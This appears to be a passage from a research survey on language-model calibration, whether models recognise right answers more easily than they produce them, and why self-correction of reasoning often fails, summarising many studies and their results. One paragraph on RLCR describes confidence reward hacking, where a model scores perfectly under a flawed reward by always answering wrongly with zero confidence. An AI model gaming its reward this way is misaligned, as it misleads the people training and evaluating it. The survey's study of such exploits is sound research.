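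Returning to the pretraining loss can also help. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks after its reinforcement learning. For mathematics and trivia, they trained on the model's own correct solutions, which helped preserve its accuracy. The average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.806 to 0.879. On the same data, reinforcement learning and preference tuning made confidence less reliable. But the training covered the tested tasks and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. The improvement therefore shows that a model can learn calibrated self-assessment with a suitable loss, but not that the base model's original calibration returned by itself.

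Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. In a method called RLCR, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes, the model states a confidence c with its answer and receives

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when c equals p, and it is then p². A model therefore gains both from stating its confidence accurately and from being right more often. Without the first z, it could get a perfect score by always giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this kind of exploit confidence reward hacking and sets out conditions that prevent it.

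Even a reward with the right optimum can cause problems during training. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but left Qwen3-8B less accurate than ordinary RLVR did. They argue that when a model is overconfident, updates that raise accuracy tend to conflict with updates that lower confidence. They therefore applied the correctness reward to the reasoning tokens and the calibration reward to the tokens that state the confidence. They scored the confidence partly by comparing it with the share of the model's attempts at the question that were correct. This cut the calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR. They still rewarded the reasoning for correct answers as usual, so nothing in this method restores the base model's spread of answers. The model learns to report its reliability as a separate skill, which is now part of the training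 objective.

### Why a calibrated model is not yet a checker

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the largest group always contained 60% of a model's answers and was right on 60% of questions, the model would be perfectly calibrated in the sense of Nakkiran's theorem. But its confidence would be the same on every question, so it would be useless for finding mistakes.

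A model's forecasts can also be badly calibrated but still help distinguish the problems it will solve from those it won't. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that were valid and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. Yet their AUROC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. With only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems, the AUROC is uncertain. Letting the model choose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because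 the selection favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated.

Semantic confidence also can't rate an arbitrary answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish confidence in a specific answer from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers. Counting samples measures the spread and gives a useful rating for the most common answer. But a proposed answer that appears in none of the 50 samples has a share of zero, whether it is nonsense or a correct solution that the model would hardly ever find, and a good checker would distinguish between the two.

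A base model may also be unable to report the confidence that its probabilities contain. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the base models' probabilities for the lettered options had an average calibration error of 0.06. The error was 0.10 when the researchers showed the models one option at a time and used P(True), and 0.39 when they asked for a percentage instead. The adapter experiment suggests that a base model can readily learn to predict its own answers, but the model needed extra training to do so.

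Counting answers also does not involve examining them. A checker could reread a long calculation and find a wrong sign in the fourth line, but the count shows only how often different attempts reached the same result. If every attempt contains the same wrong sign, the model's semantic confidence is 100%.

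## Is a right answer easier for a model to recognise than to produce?

To catch a mistake it makes in every attempt, a model would have to examine the answer, and many people expect that to be easier than producing it. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list, and checking a finished sudoku takes much less time than solving one. In language models, researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) divides it into three kinds, concerning facts, computation and taste.

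### Facts, computation and taste

The argument about computation usually appeals to P versus NP, an open question in computer science. P contains the yes-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those where a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.) Most computer scientists expect that some NP problems are not in P, which would make some solutions much harder to find than to check. Nobody has proved this, so Davidson and colleagues go too far when they call finding a solution "provably harder" for many problems.

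Even if P and NP do differ, checking an answer is easier than finding it only when the answer has a short proof that someone can check. If the task is to find two factors of 8,051, one multiplication checks the answer, 83 and 97. But if the task is to multiply 83 by 97, the answer 8,051 comes with no proof, and the obvious check is to do the multiplication again. Many mathematics tests for language models ask only for a final number, so a checker that isn't shown the working may have to solve the problem itself. P versus NP also concerns how the work grows as problems get longer, so it doesn't settle whether a particular model has learned to check anything.

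The comparison doesn't explain the gap between recognising a correct fact and producing one. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" contains no proof, so a model that can't look it up has to rely on memory, whether it is naming the capital or confirming it. Davidson's team suggests two other explanations. One is that recognition and recall are partly separate processes in people. The other is that a verdict is a choice between two words, whereas a written answer has to be right at every token.

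Taste is the hardest of the three to study. People can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him, and some language models prefer answers from stronger models to their own. But beauty has no answer key, so researchers can't easily measure how well a person or model judges it.

### Teaching models 150 invented facts

Nobody knows how often a language model has read a particular real fact, which makes it hard to study when the model learns to produce the fact and when it learns to check it. Davidson and colleagues therefore used 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They had a language model write ten differently worded sentences for each fact, then trained eight models on these sentences. They used two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2),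 one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

The models trained only on statements, so they never practised answering "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" or judging whether Hoibalbali was the right answer. After each pass through the statements, the researchers asked both kinds of question. They worded each checking question in two ways, asking whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that always agreeing would not raise a model's score.

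Models in every family and at both sizes learned to check the facts before they learned to produce them. At some points in training, a model checked answers with accuracy well above chance but could produce almost none of them. This gap between checking and producing usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss did not reflect these changes and could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

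Next, the researchers trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in the larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer for each fact. The models then produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to check, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. It is unsurprising, because no sentence stated that the old answer was wrong. Accepting both may even be reasonable for some facts, since a drug can cure more than one disease.

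A model that only recognises which names go together would probably also accept both answers. The tests could not rule this out because, according to the paper's appendix, their false statements paired an invented answer with a real question, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. The researchers avoided pairing an imaginary drug with the wrong imaginary disease because they thought the correct verdict would be unclear. But a model could reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria because it had never seen the two names together, or because it already knew the real malaria drugs. A model may therefore pass the test by recognising familiar pairings, which is a much weaker ability than finding an error in a calculation.

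The experiment also can't explain where the checking skill comes from. All eight models had been through post-training and could already answer yes-no questions. The researchers chose such models so that a poor grasp of instructions would not affect the results. The experiment shows that a model can apply an existing checking skill to a new fact without practising on that fact. To study the origin of the skill, researchers would have to start with models that lacked it.

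### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families. They couldn't control what these commercial models had read, so they used three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024 that attract different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. For each record, they asked the model for the value, and then asked it separately to judge the true value and an altered one. The altered index values were up to 2% off, the scores were off by 1 to 10 points, and the lottery draws had two of the five main numbers changed.

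The results followed the same order as in the training experiment. With very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor check a record. With more, they could check it but often could not produce it, and with plenty they could do both. They could do both for stock prices from earlier years than for basketball scores, and they never fully reached that stage for lottery numbers.

Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle stage. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for 50% of them, accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. Suppose two friends remember different scores for a game, one of them correctly, and ask GPT-5.4 to judge each. If the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

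A fair comparison has to allow for guessing, which gets half of yes-no questions right but almost never produces the score of a basketball game. A model that could produce the scores of 50% of the games, judged those games correctly and guessed on the rest would get 75% of its verdicts right. GPT-5.4 got 84%, so on these games it could recognise some scores that it couldn't produce.

The averages over all three kinds of record are much less convincing. The last column of the table gives the score each model would get if it could judge only the values it can produce and guessed on the rest.

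| Model | Values produced correctly | True values accepted | False values rejected | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts expected with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
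| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

Every model is within two points of the score expected with guessing, except GPT-5.4 nano, which did worse than chance. Davidson and colleagues report a gap of 28 points for GPT-5.4 (73 minus 45), but guessing alone would produce a gap that large. They define a correction for guessing elsewhere in the paper but do not apply it to this figure. The better evidence for a factual gap in these models comes from particular ranges, such as the 2013 games, and worse results on other records must cancel it out in the averages.

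More reasoning did not help the models produce the facts, and it made some of them more likely to accept the values they were shown, true or false. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of true values it accepted from 71% to 91%, but reduced the share of false values it rejected from 54% to 43%.

A fourth test used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting a song that had held the stated position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The researchers see this as a trace of the multi-verse state. The models might also just remember roughly when a song was popular, which would make songs from nearby weeks harder to reject.

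### Answers a model recognises but can't find

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report a comparison that guessing affects less. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that originally led up to it. To count the fact as known, they also required the model to answer four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. For example, a model might have to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33% of them.

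Models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the original text than on direct questions, but not when they could choose from four options. Guessing helps equally on both kinds of question, so it can't explain why the difference disappeared. By reasoning before answering, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped much more here than in the tests on stock prices and scores, perhaps because a Wikipedia fact has more connections to other facts than a lottery draw does.

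In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 post-trained open models a much smaller hint on factual questions, the first token of the right answer. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But the first token can also help a model guess an answer it doesn't know, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without remembering anything about the Games.

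To separate recognition from guessing, the researchers compared the right first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. For the Olympics question, the wrong token might be "L", as in London. They used only questions where the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates. The four models tested showed a modest ability to recognise the right answer, continuing more confidently from the right token than from the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

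A model's confidence scores also did little to help it find the answer by itself. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters and keep the continuation with the best score. One of the candidates was correct for two-thirds of the questions, yet the search improved accuracy no more than a standard search method did. Self-checking depends on comparing the model's confidence after different starts, and the model was usually more confident after its own wrong start than after the right one.

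*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports more extreme cases, in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

### What a model's errors imply about checking

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a mathematical link between producing statements and checking them. They divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid statements. They then imagine a checking test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and the other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely.

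Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can turn it into a checker for this test. The checker accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The proof compares the checker's mistakes with the errors the model generates.

The checker's first kind of mistake is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because errors are half the test and all are equally likely. But the checker accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. So the errors that the checker accepts make up at least twice as much of the model's output as of the test.

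The checker's other kind of mistake is to reject a valid statement. Suppose that statements with probabilities at or below the threshold make up 10% of the training text. They are all valid, but the checker rejects them, and these mistakes make up 5% of the test. If the model's output resembles the training text in this respect, about 10% of what it generates also falls at or below the threshold. Very little of that can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 10% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the checker's 5%.

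Adding the two kinds together gives

$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{checking error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The term |V|/|E| covers the valid statements at or below the threshold. The term δ is the difference between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. It should be small in a base model for the same reason that semantic confidence tends to match accuracy, which is that rescaling the probabilities would otherwise lower the loss.

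Suppose, for example, a model has never read a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and every date falls just below it. The checker rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. According to the formula, the model must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

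In this example the model can neither produce the date nor recognise it, so recognising the answer is no easier than producing it. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to facts that follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Other problems are out of reach because they require too much computation. The answer to "What is the decryption of this message?" may be fixed, but working it out without the key can take more computation than any model has.

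The formula also implies that a good generator can be used as a good checker. If a model generates errors 10% of the time and the correction terms are negligible, the checker is wrong on at most 5% of the test. But the test uses random errors, unlike the ones a model makes itself. If a model gives the right birthday 90% of the time and one particular wrong date 10% of the time, the checker accepts both dates, because both probabilities are far above 1/364. This barely affects its score on the test, where that wrong date is only one of 364. But when it judges the model's own answers, it accepts all of them, including the 10% that are wrong.

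The proof also doesn't show that the model can report what its probabilities contain. Someone outside the model has to read them and apply the threshold. Asking the model whether the date is correct produces a different number, its P(True), which the proof doesn't connect to those probabilities.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, explain why the probability that a model produces an answer should often differ from the score it gives that answer when checking it. A model asked to name a noble gas will choose helium much more often than oganesson, although a good checker should accept both. The probability of producing an answer therefore depends on both how correct it is and how common it is.

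Rodriguez and colleagues propose dividing an answer's probability when the model is asked for a correct answer by its probability when the model is asked for an incorrect one. Suppose these probabilities are 30% and 0.03% for helium, and 0.1% and 0.0001% for oganesson. The ratio is 1,000 for both elements, so the difference in their popularity cancels out. Under some assumptions, the researchers show that this ratio would match the odds of a "yes" verdict for an ideal agent with consistent beliefs. Language models are not such agents, and the researchers had to train them to bring the ratio and the odds closer together.

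Other researchers measure the gap by how well a model's answers and verdicts agree. *RankAlign* (2025), for example, uses the correlation between the log-odds of an answer and the log-odds of "yes" when the model judges that answer. A high correlation is not evidence that a model checks well, because a model that accepts its own wrong answers can also have one.

### The Generative AI Paradox

Some evidence appears to point the other way. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading, summaries, common sense and logical inference. In the production test, workers judged whether the models' responses and the datasets' human-written responses were correct. In the selection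 test, models and people chose the right response from a set of options. At least one of the models beat humans at production but did worse than them at selection on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on seven.

The gap between GPT-4 and people widened when the wrong options were harder to rule out. GPT-4 scored 100% at picking the right summary of a news article when the wrong options were about something else, but only 19% when they contained subtle errors. People were accurate on both versions. The easy version alone would have made GPT-4 look like a much better checker than it is, which is also a reason for caution about the malaria questions in the invented-facts experiment.

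West and colleagues also tested whether the models understood their own writing. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a passage, such as an article to fit a given summary, and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. The researchers used only passages that people had judged to be correct. The models often answered incorrectly, and people who read the same passages did better. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design. The researchers assumed that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but did not test this.

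These results do not contradict a generation-verification gap, because they compare models with people. The hypothesis is that a model will be worse at selecting than a person who produces equally good work. Such a model could still be better at selecting than at producing. The image models in the study did better at selection than at production, and the researchers counted them as support for the paradox because people were better still at selection. The image tests also used separate systems for the two tasks, with Midjourney creating the pictures and other models judging them.

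The two tasks also differ in how strict they are. Many summaries of an article are acceptable, so a model can succeed by writing a safe one, but to select the right summary it has to notice the errors planted in the others. West and colleagues suggest that training rewards reproducing text directly and encourages understanding only where it helps with reproduction. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments can't test it because they did not vary the training.

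Evidence from models later than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from other tasks. *GuessBench* (2025) used 100 structures that people had built in Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 80% of the time when drawing a structure from its name, but only 40% of the time when naming one from a picture. Naming a structure requires producing a word, so this does not test whether the model could recognise the right name. *UQ* (2025) found that, on hard questions, models' ability to judge other models' answers grew faster than their ability to answer as the models improved. The trend was noisy across model families, and OpenAI's o3 was a better judge than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though Gemini was better at answering.

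## Why did models fail when told to correct their own reasoning?

If a model finds a right answer easier to recognise than to produce, it should be able to improve its work by reviewing it. In early 2023 this seemed to work. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it using the comments, for up to four rounds. The method needed no further training, only a few examples in each prompt. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, it raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average.

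Most of the improvement was on tasks without a single right answer. For example, GPT-4's revised replies in a dialogue beat its first replies in 74.6% of comparisons. On grade-school word problems, revision raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT got about a quarter of these problems wrong, yet 94% of its comments on its own answers amounted to "everything looks good". When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy in mathematics rose by more than five points.

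Unclear initial instructions explain part of the gain from self-correction reported elsewhere. In one task, ChatGPT had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised the share it included from 44% to 67%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the first prompt did not clearly ask for all the concepts, whereas the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. When they asked for all the concepts at the start, the first attempt included 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

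### Answer, review, answer again

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, here answered from memory). The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last column, the researchers used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

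| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped once right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

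Two earlier studies had reported large gains on these tests, but both had used the answer key in this way. A model that stops as soon as it is right can never spoil a right answer. On multiple-choice questions, the key also allows progress by elimination. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong at first. Someone guessing at random among the four remaining options, with two tries, would get half of those right and finish at 87.9%. GPT-3.5 finished at 89.7%, so its gain is little evidence of useful review. (GPT-4 gained less than a guesser would have.)

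Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the word problems. When a change affected correctness, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Reviewing also uses extra computation, which could go toward more attempts instead. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues compared a debate between copies of ChatGPT with a majority vote, allowing nine responses for each. The debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%.

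### Puzzles that are easy to check

Checking a word problem may mean solving it again, so these failures could reflect the difficulty of the problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, therefore chose puzzles that a short program can check. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours points so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same game with actions renamed to words such as "succumb".

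GPT-4 tried 100 puzzles of each kind. It either answered once or revised its answer for up to 15 rounds, using feedback from a second GPT-4 prompt or from a conventional program whose verdicts were always correct. In another setup, GPT-4 made up to 25 fresh attempts without feedback, and the program picked out a correct one if there was one. The last two columns of the table show how GPT-4 judged larger sets of proposed solutions.

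| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as checker | Solved with program as checker | Solved in 25 fresh attempts | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

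In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 right solutions. Only five of the 30 solutions it accepted were right, or 17%, compared with 24% of the whole set, so its verifier gain was negative. It did much better on Game of 24, where 87% of its verdicts were correct, but that was still not accurate enough for a long run of revisions. If it has a 10.4% chance of accepting each wrong expression, and the chances are independent, then over a run of 15 wrong expressions it has an 81% chance of accepting one as the final answer.

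The program in the table reported only whether a solution was right. When it also identified the first error, the success rate in Blocksworld rose from 60% to 87%, but the rates on the other three puzzles changed by no more than two percentage points. Since fresh attempts did at least as well on those three, most of the benefit there came from making many guesses and having a reliable way to choose between them.

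These failures count against the idea that a model that can produce solutions can automatically check them. To check a colouring, GPT-4 had only to go through the list of connections and compare two colours each time, but its critiques mentioned connections that did not exist. Even when a short checking procedure exists, a model may not have learned to carry it out. Checking a plan takes the same steps in both versions of Blocksworld, yet GPT-4 rejected 15.5% of correct plans in one and 97.1% in the other. Stechly and colleagues argue that complexity theory is irrelevant to models that work mainly by approximate retrieval. The effect of renaming the actions fits that view, though it could also mean that GPT-4 had learned a real procedure that depended on familiar words.

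### Finding an error, fixing it and leaving right answers alone

A review can fail because the model misses an error, because it can't fix an error it has found, or because it changes an answer that was right. Suppose a model's accuracy is a before the review, and that the review fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. The new accuracy is

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

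Self-correction raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of answers that were right at first, f is the share of wrong answers the model fixes, and b is the share of right answers it spoils. Before GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 word problems, 191 were right and nine were wrong. Even if it had fixed all nine, spoiling ten of the others would have lowered its accuracy. Mistaking right answers for wrong ones is therefore a much bigger risk for a strong model than for a weak one.

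*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately. It used 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the tasks, people with no special expertise marked the first mistake in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked the mistakes for the fifth. GPT-4, the best of five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of the chains. Asking about each step separately, and letting the model reason about each, made it more likely to report a mistake in a chain that had none.

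To test whether PaLM 2 could fix mistakes, a program cut each chain off just before the marked mistake and had the model write a different step and continue. Depending on the task, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers. Cutting the chains at random places corrected between 5% and 22%, so knowing the location helped. Cutting at the marked mistake also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong, though some of the right answers had rested on faulty reasoning. The paper's title still overstates the model's ability to fix mistakes, since most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. PaLM 2 also only had to try again from a sound starting point, which did not require understanding its mistake.

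### Were the prompts to blame?

Some of the prompts implied that the answer was wrong. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", its accuracy on CommonSenseQA halved. The wrong options on that test often sound plausible, so a model told to look for problems can easily switch to one of them.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that self-correction works if the prompts are neutral and the temperature is zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable token. Their prompts avoided even the words "correct" and "incorrect", asking, for example, whether the response gave "the most appropriate answer". The table shows percent accuracy at temperature zero, averaged across six sets of questions.

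| Model | First answer | After review, "find problems" prompts | After review, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.09 | 80.52 | 89.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 56.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 74.76 |

The neutral prompts prevented most of the damage, which is good evidence that suggestive wording caused much of it. The results are much weaker evidence that models can correct their errors, because the average gains were only about half a percentage point to one point. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or one more right answer out of 1,221. Some models gained much more, such as Qwen2.5-14B, which rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on word problems. But the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 85.2% on its first attempt, so something other than reasoning, such as the answer format, may have lowered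 the larger model's first score.

Temperature matters less than Liu and colleagues suggest. They found that raising it hurt GPT-3.5's reviews but not GPT-4's, and they attribute this to GPT-3.5's tendency to give its verdict before its reasons, so that one randomly chosen token could decide the outcome. But Huang and colleagues had already used temperature zero for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and reviews still made both less accurate. With their mildest prompt, GPT-4 Turbo lost half a percentage point on each test after two reviews, while Llama 2 fell from 62% to 41.5% on word problems.

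### Errors planted in a model's own reasoning

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven open models correct themselves partway through a solution without being asked. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered part of it, for instance by changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued from the altered text, which was presented as its own.

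Two of the seven models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, were trained to reason at length. On grade-school word problems, R1's accuracy fell from 96.4% without an alteration to 89.3% with one, and QwQ's fell from 95.2% to 66.4%. Two ordinary post-trained models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, still solved 43.1% and 41.8%. The three smallest models solved only 9–12%. In one solution, Llama calculated overtime pay at the altered rate of 1.5, then noticed that the problem gave a rate of 1.2 and started again. Silver and colleagues conclude that training for long reasoning amplifies an ability that models already have.

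That is plausible for errors of this kind, but many of them contradict the problem statement, which is still in the model's context. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be easier to notice than a model's own. Recovery can also depend on style. When a different model had written the opening, QwQ solved only 24% of the altered problems. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also reports that changes of style, like errors, can impair recovery.

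Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how much depends on whose error it appears to be. He put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and counted how often 14 open models without long-reasoning training reached the right answer. His measure, the blind spot, is

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

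The average blind spot was 64.5%, so a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message would correct only about 28% in its own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often fix these errors but did not start doing so on their own. Tsui attributes this to post-training data. In five ordinary collections of example responses, the median response contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two collections written by reasoning models, the median counts were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

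A failure to start explains much less about the errors models make naturally. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Every item in his main test also contained an error, a limitation it shares with the earlier experiments with "Wait," on partly trained base models.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models accurately identified unhelpful thoughts when asked, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when an error is planted in their chain of thought, these models often still give the right final answer without visibly correcting the error.

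### What still holds for newer models

GPT-4 failed to correct its answers to puzzles that are easy to check, but some newer models can. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models on SAT, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Like graph colouring, SAT is hard to solve in general but easy to check. After one review, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, correcting half of its wrong answers and spoiling only 6% of its right ones, a pattern that random changes would not produce. However, only the review prompt told the models to check the clauses one by one, so the result shows that they could follow a checking procedure, not that they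 would have thought of it themselves.

Reviews helped less where there was no such procedure. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 22 right at first. On review, it abandoned 17 of those answers and corrected 22 wrong ones, for a net gain of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it made nearly as many right answers wrong as it fixed. Gains were larger on the open-ended questions of another reasoning test, where DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0%. But the first prompt on that test asked for a precise short answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning the review allowed.

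Locating errors has become easier for models, at least when the reasoning comes in clear steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers had each model write one step at a time, told it which answers were wrong, and asked it to find the first faulty step. The models went back to a point before the first error in 36–90% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 17–67% for ordinary chains of thought. Restarting from such a point produced a right answer 2.7 times as often as restarting after the error. Three Claude models voted on where the first errors were, so the percentages are approximate.

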